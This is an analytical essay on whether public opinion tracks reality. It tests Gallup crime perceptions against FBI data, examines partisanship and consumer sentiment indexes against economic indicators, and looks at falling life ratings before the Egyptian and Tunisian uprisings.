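The table compares answers to Gallup's polls with the FBI's crime rates. "Up" and "down" mean that the rate per head rose or fell from the previous year. The 1992 poll took place around the end of February, so its row uses the change from 1990 to 1991.

| Poll | More crime in the US | More crime in own area | All reported crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
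| 1989 | 84% | 53% | up | up |
| 1990 | 84% | 51% | up | up |
| 1992 | 89% | 54% | up | up |
| 1993 | 87% | not asked | down | up |
| 1996 | 71% | 46% | down | down |
| 1997 | 64% | 46% | down | down |
| 1998 | 52% | 31% | down | down |
| 2000 | 47% | 34% | down | down |
| 2001 | 41% | 26% | up | up |
| 2002 | 62% | 37% | down | same |
| 2003 | 60% | 40% | down | up |
| 2004 | 53% | 37% | down | down |
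| 2005 | 67% | 47% | down | up |
| 2006 | 68% | 51% | down | up |
| 2007 | 71% | 51% | down | down |
| 2008 | 67% | 44% | down | down |
| 2009 | 74% | 51% | down | down |
| 2010 | 66% | 49% | down | down |
| 2011 | 68% | 48% | down | down |
| 2013 | 64% | 41% | down | down |
| 2014 | 63% | 44% | down | down |
| 2015 | 70% | 46% | down | up |
| 2016 | 70% | 45% | down | up |
| 2017 | 68% | 40% | down | down |
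| 2018 | 60% | 39% | down | down |
| 2019 | 64% | 43% | down | same |
| 2020 | 78% | 38% | down | up |
| 2021 | 74% | 51% | down | up |
| 2022 | 78% | 56% | up | down |
| 2023 | 77% | 55% | down | down |
| 2024 | 64% | 49% | down | down |
| 2025 | 49% | 30% | down | down |

In 29 of these 32 polls, a majority said there was more crime. To find out whether that answer helps distinguish rising crime from falling crime, we can calculate its likelihood ratio, which is the share of polls with such a majority when crime was rising, divided by the share when crime was falling.

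Overall crime rose in five of the poll years, and a majority said so in four. It fell in the other 27, and a majority still said it had risen in 25 of them. The likelihood ratio is (4/5) / (25/27), or 0.86. For murder, leaving out the two years when the rate barely changed, it is (11/12) / (16/18), or 1.03. For violent crime, it is between 1.1 and 1.2, depending on the FBI estimates used for 2022. These ratios are all close to 1, so the majority's answer carried almost no information about whether crime was rising. Someone who put the chance that murder was rising at 50% should have raised it to 51% after hearing that most Americans believed crime was up.

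The public's rare cheerful answers about crime were no more informative than its usual pessimistic ones. A majority answered "more crime" in all but three polls, and one of those three was in 2001, when both murder and overall crime rose slightly. Gallup attributes that year's low figure to a surge of national solidarity after the attacks of 11 September.

### Changes in the answers

The majority's answer is not very informative, but the size of the majority ranges from 52% to 89%. The next table therefore also counts how often the share saying "more crime" rose between polls about a year apart. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two polls has a margin of nearly 6, so the table lists rises of at least 6 points separately.

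| Answer | Years when murder rose | Years when murder fell | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority says more crime in the US | 11 of 12 | 16 of 18 | 1.0 |
| National share rises | 4 of 9 | 4 of 15 | 1.7 |
| National share rises by 6 points or more | 3 of 9 | 1 of 15 | 5.0 |
| Majority says more crime in own area | 5 of 11 | 4 of 18 | 2.0 |
| Local share rises | 5 of 9 | 3 of 15 | 2.8 |
| Local share rises by 6 points or more | 2 of 9 | 1 of 15 | 3.3 |

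A large jump in the national share was five times as likely in years when murder rose as in years when it fell. That ratio would justify investigating, but it rests on only four jumps. If one more jump had come in a year when murder fell, the ratio would have been 2.5. Even if the jumps had nothing to do with murder, there would be about a 13% chance that at least three of the four came in years when murder rose. The years also aren't really independent, because murder tends to rise for several years in a row, so the twelve rising years come from perhaps five separate episodes.

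The ratio excludes the largest jump, in 2002, when the share of people who believed crime was rising went from 41% to 62% while the murder rate barely changed. Much of that jump was probably a return to normal after autumn 2001.

Jumps in the national share are no guide to overall crime. The share rose by at least 6 points five times, and overall reported crime fell every time. Local answers track overall crime better. A majority saw more crime in their own area in four of the five polls when overall crime rose and in only five of the 26 when it fell, so such majorities were 4.2 times as common when crime was rising. But three of those four polls were between 1989 and 1992, so this evidence comes mostly from one crime wave.

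Beliefs may also lag behind events. The murder rate began to fall in 2022, but the share of people who said crime was up nationally stayed at 78% that year and 77% the next, before dropping to 64% in 2024. Similarly, 71% still said crime was up in 1996, after overall crime had been falling for about five years. If people take a year or two to notice a change, comparing their answers with the same year's crime figures understates what they know, and polls give poor early warning of changes in crime.

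### Why the public noticed murder

Lopez and Graham reached similar conclusions by comparing public opinion with crime rates over time. Between 2005 and 2024, an average of 69% of Americans said crime was up, although crime rates fell in nearly every year. Changes in opinion usually did not match changes in overall crime, but they did follow large shifts in the homicide rate.

The clearest case is 2020, when homicide rose by 31% and the share of people who thought crime had risen nationally went from 64% to 78%. Yet the share who thought it had risen in their own area fell from 43% to 38%, and the share afraid to walk alone at night within a mile of home fell from 37% to 29%.

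Both sets of answers may have been reasonable. Murder is so rare that most people don't know a victim even after a rise of nearly a third, so they must have learned about the rise from the news. The crime they could see for themselves was mostly property crime, which fell that year. The national judgment was the better guide to murder here because it drew on something other than personal experience.

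Lopez and Graham also analysed answers from about 7,500 people surveyed between 2009 and 2021. Each additional type of crime that a household had suffered in the past year was associated with about 30% higher odds of saying that national crime was up, and 56% higher odds of saying that local crime was up. People in counties with more property crime were also more likely to say that crime was rising. The county's violent crime rate made no reliable difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors. Burglary and theft are about seven times as common as violence, so more people come across them.

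Fear has fallen much less than crime has. The rate of violent victimization measured by surveys fell by about 70% between the early 1990s and 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of people afraid to walk alone at night near home fell from 43% to 35%.

### The fall in pessimism in 2025

In October 2025, 49% of Americans said national crime was up, compared with 64% a year earlier. Gallup took FBI figures for 2024 as confirmation that Americans were right to be less pessimistic, but the question was about the year leading up to October 2025. Figures for 2025 cover most of that period and show a larger fall. According to The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds*, violent crime fell by 9.3% in 2025, the largest annual drop in national estimates going back to 1936, and the murder rate fell by 18.5%.

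This looks like a public that noticed a real improvement. But Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president between the two polls, and the answers changed very differently by party. The Washington Times (2025) gives the shares who said national crime was up:

| | October 2024 | October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 90% | 54% | −36 |
| Independents | 68% | 49% | −19 |
| Democrats | 29% | 46% | +17 |

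The Republican and Democratic changes, split in the same way as those in satisfaction with the country, consist of a shared fall of 9.5 points and a partisan part of 26.5 points. Most of the change was therefore partisan, although the fall among independents suggests that some of it was not.

Party loyalty has long affected answers about crime. The crime analyst Jeff Asher notes in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026) that in all but five of Gallup's last 32 surveys, supporters of the president's party were less likely than their opponents to say crime was rising.

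Changes in opinion between 2023 and 2026 give more reason to think that people had noticed the fall in crime. In 2023, 90% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats said crime was up. By October 2026, those shares had fallen to 35% and 45%, and the national figure was 46%. Democrats had become more positive about crime despite losing the presidency, so opposition to the president alone can't explain their answers. But they may have had another political reason to say crime was down. By 2025, many Democratic politicians were citing the fall in crime to argue against Trump's deployment of troops in American cities, so a Democrat could support the party by giving that answer.

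Official full-year figures for 2026 aren't available yet, but the fall appears to be continuing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. on track to have historically low number of homicides in 2026* (2026) reports that homicides in 30 cities were 18% lower in the first half of the year than a year earlier. If the full-year figures confirm this, the likelihood ratio of a national majority rises only from 1.03 to 1.09.

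### Whether local answers escape partisanship

Newport argues that partisanship disappears when Americans consider their own area, where they have first-hand knowledge. In 2025, 11% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats called local crime extremely or very serious, compared with 65% and 37% for national crime. (These figures count independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

The trend question gives a different result. In October 2024, 69% of Republicans said crime had risen in their own area, compared with 23% of Democrats. The two groups tend to live in different places, but crime is unlikely to have risen in most Republican neighbourhoods and few Democratic ones while it fell nationally. The Marshall Project's *Are Americans Worried About Crime?* (2025) found a similar partisan pattern in 25 years of Gallup data. People see less crime in their neighbourhood, and are less afraid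 to walk there at night, when their party holds the presidency.

One explanation is that people know how their area is doing and answer the trend question to support their side. Another is that few people can tell whether burglary in their town is up or down on last year, so they fall back on what they believe about the country. People can much more easily tell whether their area has a serious crime problem. Local answers are therefore a safer check on national ones when the question is about current conditions than about change.

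Opinions of particular cities are similarly uneven. *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety* (Saad, 2026) reports that more Americans rated those two cities as safe in 2026 than at any time since 1990, while ratings of Minneapolis and Seattle fell to record lows. Minneapolis was one of only four cities in the mid-year figures with more homicides than in the same months of 2019, so its poor rating has some basis. But Asher found that five of the six cities people considered least safe were on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. A city can improve and still be dangerous, but that wouldn't explain why Republicans and Democrats now rate cities very differently when, according to Asher, they mostly didn't 20 years ago.

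### Five explanations for the mistake

Esberg and Mummolo tested five possible reasons why most Americans wrongly believe that crime is rising. They used Gallup polls, crime records and three experiments they ran in 2017 and 2018 with about 7,100 participants in total.

To test whether vague questions caused the mistake, the researchers defined homicide and the homicide rate, then asked whether the national rate was higher or lower in 2015 than in 2000. It had fallen from 5.5 to 4.9 per 100,000 people. Only 22% of participants who had received no information about crime answered correctly. Because "I don't know" counted as wrong, this doesn't mean that the other 78% believed the rate had risen. Offering 25 cents for the right answer reduced errors by only about 5 percentage points, which suggests that most people weren't just giving answers that suited their politics, though a larger reward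 might have revealed more people who were.

To answer the precise question, people also have to remember a long way back. The murder rate had risen sharply in 2015 and 2016, so a participant in March 2017 who thought it had risen could have been right about recent years but wrong about the whole period.

Esberg and Mummolo next tested whether people assume that the country resembles the place where they live. People in counties where crime was high or rising were no more likely to be wrong about the nation than people elsewhere. This seems to conflict with Lopez and Graham's finding about property crime, but Esberg and Mummolo compared groups of counties, while Lopez and Graham estimated the effect of the property crime rate after allowing for income, education and many other characteristics. If local crime does affect national judgments, the effect is probably modest.

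Participants who read the FBI's figures were between 42 and 55 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those who read about a European football match. In the third experiment, the gain was 42 points for participants who read the figures alone and 27 points for those who read them at the end of a news story about a double homicide. The story without the figures had no significant effect on accuracy. But few participants knew the right answer to begin with, so the story could not have lowered accuracy by much.

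The fourth explanation was that politicians mislead their own supporters. In the second experiment, some participants read a statement from an unnamed senator of their own party who cast doubt on the FBI's data. On its own, the statement had no clear effect on their answers. When participants also saw the figures, accuracy still rose by 48 points, slightly less than when they saw the figures alone. The statement did make people less confident in their own answers and in the FBI. A single message in an experiment is a weak substitute for years of campaigning, and the 36-point fall among Republicans in 2025 suggests that party can affect these beliefs much more than the senator's statement did.

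Finally, Esberg and Mummolo looked for signs that white Americans' fears about race were responsible. White participants were right about as often as Latino participants and slightly more often than Black participants. Seeing the figures also improved white participants' accuracy more, by 50 points compared with 34 in the other two groups. Changes in the racial make-up of people's neighbourhoods made little difference. Esberg and Mummolo acknowledge that these tests can't rule out a stereotype that all three groups share.

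They conclude that people are wrong mainly because they seldom see the statistics, or see them buried in stories about individual crimes. The experiments show convincingly that people will accept the figures, but a lack of information doesn't explain why the errors go in one direction. If people simply didn't know, about as many should guess that crime is down as that it is up, but in 2023, 77% said "more" and 16% said "less". Something else must lead people to guess that crime is up, and news about individual crimes is the obvious candidate, even though one article had no effect.

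Newport suggests that some people say "more crime" to express dissatisfaction with crime in general, whatever the trend. If so, the share who say "more" should have fallen as crime became rarer. It did fall in the 1990s, but between 2005 and 2019 it stayed between 60% and 74% while overall crime fell by about a third.

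## What the economy shows about personal and national ratings

People have more first-hand evidence about the economy than about crime, because everyone buys things and most adults have worked for a wage. Pollsters ask about both personal finances and the country's economy, so we can check which answers changed when economic conditions did.

### The Federal Reserve's household survey

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveys American adults in the last three months of each year and reports the results in *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)*. The first three columns of figures below give the share who chose one of the two most favourable answers about their own finances, their local economy and the national economy. The last column comes from a separate question about whether people are better or worse off than a year earlier.

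| Year | Own finances | Local economy | National economy | Worse off than a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 74% | 57% | 41% | 15% |
| 2018 | 75% | 64% | 51% | 13% |
| 2019 | 75% | 63% | 50% | 14% |
| 2020 | 75% | 43% | 26% | 24% |
| 2021 | 78% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| 2022 | 73% | 38% | 18% | 35% |
| 2023 | 72% | 42% | 22% | 31% |
| 2024 | 73% | 46% | 29% | 29% |
| 2025 | 73% | 45% | 26% | 28% |

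The questions about personal finances and the economy use different answer scales. People describe their own finances as "living comfortably", "doing okay", "just getting by" or "finding it difficult to get by", but they rate the local and national economies as "excellent", "good", "only fair" or "poor". Someone with unremarkable finances will probably say "doing okay", which counts as favourable, while someone who thinks the economy is unremarkable will probably say "only fair", which doesn't. The 47-point difference between ratings of own finances and the national economy in 2025 therefore probably overstates the optimism gap. Ratings of the local and national economies, which use the same scale, differed by 19 points.

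Changes over time are easier to interpret. Favourable ratings of people's own finances stayed between 72% and 78%, while those of the national economy ranged from 18% to 51%. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the national figure fell from 50% to 26%. The personal figure didn't move, so on its own it would not have shown that 2020 was an unusual year. Yet 14% of adults reported a layoff in the previous twelve months, compared with 3% in 2019 and 7% in 2021. (The question changed in 2020, so the 2019 figure is only roughly comparable.)

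Those personal ratings may have been accurate, since many households got through the slump in reasonable shape. The federal government sent most households relief payments in 2020, and the share of adults who would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent was 64%, almost the same as in 2019. But the share fell from 54% to 45% among people who hadn't finished high school, while it rose by a point among people with a bachelor's degree.

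The cut-off between answers may also hide changes. If few people are close to the line between "doing okay" and "just getting by", nearly everyone can lose a little without changing their answer. On the trend question, which doesn't have this problem, the share who said they were worse off rose from 14% to 24% in 2020.

Over the nine years, the national rating had a correlation of −0.88 with the share of people who were worse off, but only 0.24 with the rating of people's own finances. Nine surveys are very few, and much of the first correlation comes from a single shift around 2020. Still, it suggests that people rate the national economy lower when more of them have recently become worse off. National ratings are therefore more volatile than personal ones partly because they reflect recent changes in people's finances, while personal ratings reflect how well off people are.

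None of this shows that the national rating is at the right level. It could be consistently too low and still track changes in the economy, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too low still shows when the weather turns cold. A rating that stays at a typical level could be nearly right most of the time but would miss a downturn.

### Whether people overreact when they rate the country

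National ratings, by contrast, swing too much when judged against jobs. Fewer people rated the national economy favourably in 2022 than in 2020, although only 5% of adults reported a layoff in 2022 and the share of workers who had received a raise had risen from 36% to 54%. In 2025 the national rating was the same as in 2020, although there were half as many layoffs.

But inflation was high in 2022, and it affects nearly everyone, while layoffs affect a minority. More people said they were worse off in 2022 (35%) than in 2020 (24%), so the lower national rating is consistent with what they said about themselves. Even people who got raises could be worse off if prices rose faster than their pay. In 2025, 28% said they were worse off, also slightly more than in 2020. If people overreacted only when judging the country, we'd expect the national rating to fall in years when their answers about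 themselves gave no reason for it. The closest cases are 2021 and 2025, when it fell by 2 and 3 points.

People could still be too gloomy about both their own finances and the national economy. BCG Henderson Institute (2025), a consultancy's research arm, points out that the median income rose faster than prices while people's ratings of their own finances stayed flat. This is some evidence that personal ratings miss improvements as well as slumps.

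People's ratings of their local economy seem to respond to local conditions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), favourable ratings fell by 3 points in metropolitan areas in 2025 but rose by 6 points elsewhere. The share of people who said that higher prices had left them worse off fell much more outside metropolitan areas than in them. Partisanship could also explain these differences, because rural areas tend to vote Republican and Donald Trump took office that January.

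A stricter test of overreaction is whether sharp falls in people's ratings come before real slumps. The Federal Reserve's series is too short for this test, so economists have mostly used an older survey from the University of Michigan.

### What the Michigan index measures

The Index of Consumer Sentiment combines answers to five questions from a monthly survey of about 1,000 people. Barnes and Olivei (2013), in *The Michigan Surveys of Consumers and Consumer Spending*, give the full wording. In short, the interviewers ask:

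1. whether the respondent's family is better or worse off financially than a year ago
2. whether it will be better or worse off a year from now
3. whether the country will have good or bad times financially in the next twelve months
4. whether the country is more likely to have continuous good times over the next five years or periods of widespread unemployment or depression
5. whether now is a good or bad time to buy major household items

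Two questions are about the respondent's own finances, two are about the country, and the answer to the last could depend on either. The personal and national questions aren't matched, so subtracting one pair from the other wouldn't measure the optimism gap. The five-year question is also hard to answer favourably, since few countries have five years of continuous good times.

The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* explains the arithmetic. For each question, the score is the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, plus 100. Then

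index = (sum of the five scores) / 6.7558 + 2

If favourable and unfavourable answers balance on every question, the five scores add up to 500 and the index is 76. A reading of 55.7, the preliminary figure for December 2026, means unfavourable answers outnumbered favourable ones by an average of 27 percentage points per question. If the scores for the two national questions each fell by 50 and the other three stayed the same, the index would drop by almost 15 points, even though people overall rated their own finances no worse. A change in the index alone therefore doesn't show whether people have become gloomier about themselves or about the country.

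### How well the index predicts spending

Economists have mostly tested the index by asking whether it predicts consumer spending, which makes up most of the American economy. In *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?*, Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox (1994) found that earlier values of the index accounted for about 14% of the variation in the next quarter's spending growth. Ludvigson (2004) reviewed the research in *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending* and concluded that confidence surveys add only modestly to other indicators, such as incomes, share prices and interest rates, which contain much of the same information.

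Barnes and Olivei's results for 1987 to 2013 show how modest the addition was. Their economic data included past spending, income, wealth, oil prices, interest rates and banks' willingness to lend. The figures are adjusted R², the share of the variation in spending growth that a set of predictors accounts for, with a deduction for each extra predictor:

| Predictors | Next quarter | Next four quarters |
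|---|---|---|
| Sentiment index alone | 0.230 | 0.286 |
| Economic data alone | 0.385 | 0.422 |
| Economic data and sentiment index | 0.404 | 0.414 |
| Economic data and wider survey answers | 0.526 | 0.559 |

Once the economic data were in the model, the index added 0.019 for the next quarter and nothing for the next four quarters. The "wider survey answers" come from 42 questions in the same Michigan survey, which Barnes and Olivei condensed into three measures, one for income and wealth, one for prices and one for interest rates. The income and wealth measure moved almost in step with the index. Most of the new information came from the other two, especially the one for interest rates. Barnes and Olivei suggest that some households couldn't get cheap loans even when official rates were low. If so, their answers contained information that wasn't in the economic data.

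The comparison probably overstates the survey's predictive value, because the model was tested on the same years it was fitted to. The index has also given false alarms in real use. In the second half of 2011 it fell to levels last seen in the recession, but spending didn't slow much, and predictions that ignored the survey were more accurate. Deloitte notes that the index in 2022 would also have suggested a recession might be coming, yet the economy kept growing. These two cases weaken the conclusion of *The Usefulness of Consumer Confidence Indexes in the United States*, a Bank of Canada study, that forecasters should pay attention to large swings in confidence, especially in uncertain times.

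Other economists have asked why confidence has predictive power. People may have real news about the future, for example that their employer is expanding. Confidence may also reflect "animal spirits", changes in mood that are not based on information but still affect spending. Barsky and Sims (2012) relied mainly on the five-year question about the country and concluded that news explained most of the relationship. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) largely confirmed this with state-level data, but found a somewhat larger role for animal spirits once they included the Great Recession.

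If people cut their spending because they feel gloomy, their gloom will predict weaker spending even if they know nothing about the economy, so the prediction alone doesn't show that they judged the economy accurately. Menshikov (2025), in *Disturbed Household Beliefs and Their Lasting Impact on Consumption*, estimates that shifts in sentiment unrelated to standard economic shocks account for over 30% of the volatility in spending on durable goods. If that is right, confidence matters more to the economy than the earlier studies suggest, but it is predictive partly because it changes what people do.

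Since 2020 even the simple relationship has broken down. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) reports that the ten-year correlation between the Michigan index and annual spending growth averaged 0.69 before 2020 and is now close to zero. The correlation for an index from the Conference Board, a business research group, fell from 0.60 to about 0.35. The Chicago Fed also made forecasts using only the figures available at the time. Since 2022, these forecasts have mostly been worse when they included the Michigan index or a corrected version of it than when they left sentiment out, although including the corrected version has made them slightly better since late 2025.

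People's steady ratings of their own finances may explain why they keep spending while they think badly of the economy. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* suggests that they can do so if they spend according to their own situation. In 2020, only the national ratings reflected the economic slump. Since 2022, however, personal ratings seem to have been the better predictor of spending.

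### The missing cost of borrowing

By 2023, inflation was falling and unemployment was low, so by the usual measures Americans should have been fairly content with the economy. Unemployment was still only 4.1% in September 2024, compared with an average of 5.7% this century, according to Brookings' *The Paradox Between the Macroeconomy and Household Sentiment* (2024). Commentators called the mismatch between these conditions and Americans' low opinion of the economy a "vibecession".

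In *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living*, Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues (2024) argue that people were reacting to the cost of borrowing, a real cost that official inflation leaves out. They found that the part of consumer sentiment that unemployment and official inflation couldn't explain was strongly correlated with interest rates and the supply of credit. They then built alternative inflation measures that included borrowing costs, and these accounted for almost three quarters of the gap between actual and expected sentiment in 2023.

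A mortgage shows why the omission could matter. Suppose a house rises in price by 30% and the mortgage rate goes from 3% to 7%. The buyer's first-year interest is then 1.3 × 7/3, or about three times what it would have been. Fortune (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that interest on a new 30-year mortgage for an average house more than tripled after 2021. By one of their measures, inflation peaked at 18% in late 2022 and was still about 8% when the paper came out, according to a summary on Cattle Range (2024), a livestock trade site.

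The researchers also looked at other countries and found larger unexplained falls in sentiment where interest rates had risen more. They found little support there for explanations specific to the United States. This international comparison is probably their best evidence, since American politics can't easily explain gloom in other countries.

The true share may be less than three quarters. Most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, so the higher rates mainly affected people who were buying, moving or borrowing in other ways. The Michigan index also includes a question about whether it is a good time to buy major household items, which people often buy on credit, so that one question may account for part of the correlation. Barnes and Olivei found that people's answers about interest rates were uncorrelated with the index between 1987 and 2013. But rates tend to be high when the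 economy is strong, which could hide their effect unless the analyst allows for unemployment and inflation, as Bolhuis and colleagues did.

The explanation also fits later years less well. An inflation measure that includes borrowing costs tracks increases, so it falls once those costs stop rising, even if they stay high. The sentiment index fell from 53.3 to 49.8 in April 2026. The survey's director, Joanne Hsu, said concerns about interest rates were prominent but had changed little, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence is back to mid-2022 lows* (2026). So something else must have caused that month's fall.

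### A larger swing among Republicans

The economists Ryan Cummings and Neale Mahoney attribute part of the gloom to partisanship. They found that the Republican bias in the Michigan data was two and a half times the Democratic one, as Axios' *Trump's victory sparks consumer confidence surge* (2024) reports. The parties' opposite swings in ratings after a change of president therefore don't cancel out in the average.

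Suppose Democrats rate the economy 10 points too high when their party is in power and 10 points too low when it isn't, and Republicans do the same, but by 25 points. If the parties are equally large, the average rating is 7.5 points too low under a Democratic president and 7.5 points too high under a Republican. A change of president from one party to the other would move the average by 15 points even if the economy didn't change.

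The change from Trump to Joe Biden fit this pattern. Between 2020 and 2021, sentiment rose from 67.5 to 96 among Democrats and fell from 100.7 to 58.5 among Republicans, according to Gigafact (2024). If we weight the parties equally, the average fell by about 7 points. Rising inflation in 2021 may have caused some of that decline.

Trump's return in 2025 is a better test, because an asymmetric bias should have pushed the index up. Republicans did become far more positive. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* puts them 55 points above Democrats, while the gap between the top and bottom thirds by income is 13 points. Yet by February 2026 the index was 21% lower than in January 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Consumer Sentiment Inched Up 0.4% to 56.6 in February* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's survey, favourable ratings of the national economy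 fell from 29% to 26% between late 2024 and late 2025. Partisan bias may well have lowered the index under Biden, but it can't explain why the index was still so low a year into Trump's second term.

### Prices, and how gloomy Americans really are in 2026

Another explanation is that people care about the level of prices, which stays high after inflation has slowed. Morris (2026), in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, compares the price of essentials such as groceries and housing with what they would cost if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. For example, a $100 basket rising 2% a year would cost about $110 after five years, so if it actually costs $125, the excess is about 13%. Morris puts the actual excess for essentials at about 10 to 15% and finds it predicts sentiment better than the standard economic indicators. In *It's the prices, stupid* (2026), he adds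 that accounting for the tone of the news doesn't close the gap.

People's accounts of their own worries support him. In February 2026, about 46% of respondents to the University of Michigan's survey mentioned high prices, unprompted, when explaining how their finances had changed. By August, 36% expected inflation to cause more serious hardship than unemployment, and 6% expected the reverse (University of Michigan, 2026).

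But Morris's measure rose after 2020 and stayed high, so it will correlate with anything else that changed then and didn't change back. The Chicago Fed notes that Americans' reported happiness also shifted around 2020, so people's general mood may have worsened for other reasons. Incomes matter too. Morris accepts that wages have recently grown faster than prices, so a household can face an excess of 13% and still buy more than before.

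The rival estimates can't simply be added up, because prices, interest rates, the president's party and the tone of economic news all changed between early 2021 and late 2022. An estimate of one factor's effect will tend to include some of the effect of the others, so the shares could easily add up to more than 100%.

Events in 2026 separated some of these causes. During the Michigan survey for early March, the United States began military action in Iran and petrol prices rose. People interviewed before the attack were more positive than in February, but those interviewed in the nine days afterwards were gloomier, which erased the gain, according to FloorDaily's *Consumer Sentiment Declined 1.9% to 55.5 in Early March* (2026). The president was the same throughout. The index fell to 44.8 in May, below its lows of mid-2022. It recovered to 51.5 in November as petrol prices fell, and poorer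 households reported some relief in their own finances, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Consumer Sentiment Improves More Than Previously Estimated November* (2026). Prices move the index in the short run, though that doesn't prove they explain its low average since 2021.

The preliminary December sentiment figure rose again. But Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) notes that after the midterm elections, Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents, so politics as well as prices affected that month's change.

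The Michigan survey may also overstate how gloomy Americans are. Between April and July 2024 it moved from telephone to web interviews, and people gave less favourable answers online. Early estimates suggested that this lowered the index by about 9 or 10 points. The Chicago Fed, which compared the index with five other measures of sentiment, estimates that it now reads 25 to 30 points too low. Adding that to April's 49.8 gives about 75 to 80, which is close to the point where favourable and unfavourable answers balance.

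That correction may be too large. It assumes that the other measures are right wherever Michigan differs from them, and the result depends largely on one of them, an online survey that asks the same five questions. Econbrowser uses the smaller correction and still finds sentiment low. The change of method also can't explain the low of 2022, which came two years before the change, or the Federal Reserve's results, which come from a separate survey. In that survey, half of adults rated the national economy as good or excellent in 2019, and about a quarter did in 2025.

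## Whether own-life ratings or beliefs about others give better warning

In 2020, Americans rated the national economy much lower than in 2019 but their own finances about the same. In Egypt, by contrast, people's ratings of their own lives fell before the Arab uprisings of 2011, even though the economy was growing.

### Egypt and Tunisia before the uprisings

Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they put their present life at 7 or higher on the 0-to-10 ladder and their life in five years at 8 or higher. Clifton (2017), in *The Gallup World Poll*, sets the Egyptian share beside income per head:

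| Year | Thriving | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 29% | $8,132 |
| 2007 | 25% | $9,458 |
| 2008 | 13% | $10,116 |
| 2009 | 13% | $10,434 |
| 2010 | 12% | $10,851 |
| 2011 | 9% | $11,036 |
| 2012 | 8% | $11,210 |
| 2013 | 9% | $11,317 |

The dollar figures include inflation, so real growth between 2005 and 2010 was less than the 33% they imply. In Tunisia, the thriving share fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010, according to Israel National News. Clifton and Morales report in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* that wellbeing had fallen in every income group in both countries, although it had been recovering among the richest fifth of Egyptians since 2009.

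In *Unhappy Development*, Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues (2018) looked for the causes in Gallup interviews with 25,244 people in ten Middle Eastern and North African countries. On the same ladder, the average Egyptian rating fell from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010. Across the region, the fall between 2009 and 2010 came mainly from growing dissatisfaction with living standards, and to a lesser extent from lost income and unemployment. Economic statistics can miss such losses. When food prices rise, a family spends more without eating better, and enrolment at a free school can stay high while teachers don't turn up and parents pay for private lessons.

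Outside experts saw little of this. Foreign Policy magazine's 2010 index of failed states ranked Tunisia 118th of 177 countries, among the less fragile ones. Gallup notes that Tunisia also rose from 40th to 32nd in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking just before its government fell.

The interviews also support the idea that fear distorts own-life ratings less than judgments of the country. In those that Arampatzi and colleagues used, 0.27% of people didn't answer the ladder question, while 9.1% didn't answer the question about corruption in government. Some may not have known what to answer, but the researchers suggest that fear was also a reason.

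The Egyptian figures were a badly timed warning, though. Most of the fall in the thriving share came between 2007 and 2008, and the share then hardly changed until the uprising. An analyst who raised the alarm in 2008 would have looked wrong for more than two years.

Egyptians were gloomy about both their own lives and their country before the uprising, so these figures also don't show that own-life ratings gave a better warning than national judgments. According to Gallup, 16% called economic conditions good or excellent, compared with a median of 31% in countries with similar economies. National judgments may have been more useful before the removal of President Mohammed Morsi in 2013. In June, weeks before he was removed, a record 80% of Egyptians told Gallup that the economy was getting worse. Their ratings of their own lives were also among the worst they had ever given, but the thriving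 share had already been down to 8% the year before, so it had little room to fall.

### Countries where no uprising followed

In a post for the World Bank, Gallup presented falling life ratings as a sign of trouble that income figures did not show, and named Egypt, Tunisia, Bahrain and Syria, all of which had unrest. To know whether such ratings predict unrest, we also need to look at countries where people were just as unhappy but the government survived.

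There were several. These are the average ladder ratings for 2009 and 2010 that Arampatzi and colleagues report, with the four countries in their sample where the uprisings were most intense:

| Country or territory | Average own-life rating | Among the most intense uprisings |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 4.66 | yes |
| Palestinian territories | 4.83 | no |
| Syria | 4.86 | yes |
| Egypt | 4.88 | yes |
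| Morocco | 4.97 | no |
| Iraq | 5.07 | no |
| Tunisia | 5.17 | yes |
| Lebanon | 5.29 | no |
| Algeria | 5.58 | no |
| Jordan | 6.23 | no |

Ratings were below 5 in three of the four countries with intense uprisings and in two of the other six, which gives a likelihood ratio of (3/4) / (2/6), or 2.25. If the chance of such an uprising in a given year is normally 1%, a rating below 5 would raise it to only about 2%. Even that ratio is shaky, because it is based on ten cases and a cut-off picked with hindsight. Tunisia, where the uprisings began, had a rating of at least 5.

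Changes in the ratings better distinguish the four countries with intense uprisings from the other six. Between 2009 and 2010, the average rating fell by 0.555 points in those four countries and by 0.275 across all ten. If each country is weighted roughly by its number of interviews, the average in the other six fell by only about 0.12.

Over a longer period the contrast is weaker. Most Arab countries became richer and less happy between 2005 and 2010, according to the World Bank, and most of their governments survived. Arampatzi and colleagues cite research that found happiness fell in China while its economy grew rapidly, and no uprising followed. They don't settle why some unhappy countries had upheavals and others didn't, but point out that dissatisfaction usually leads to political action only when people see a chance of change.

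Whether discontent leads to protest depends partly on what people expect others to do. A discontented Tunisian had much more reason to join a protest if she expected her neighbours to join too, and asking about her own life couldn't reveal whether she did. Election pollsters have spent decades testing questions about what people expect others to do.
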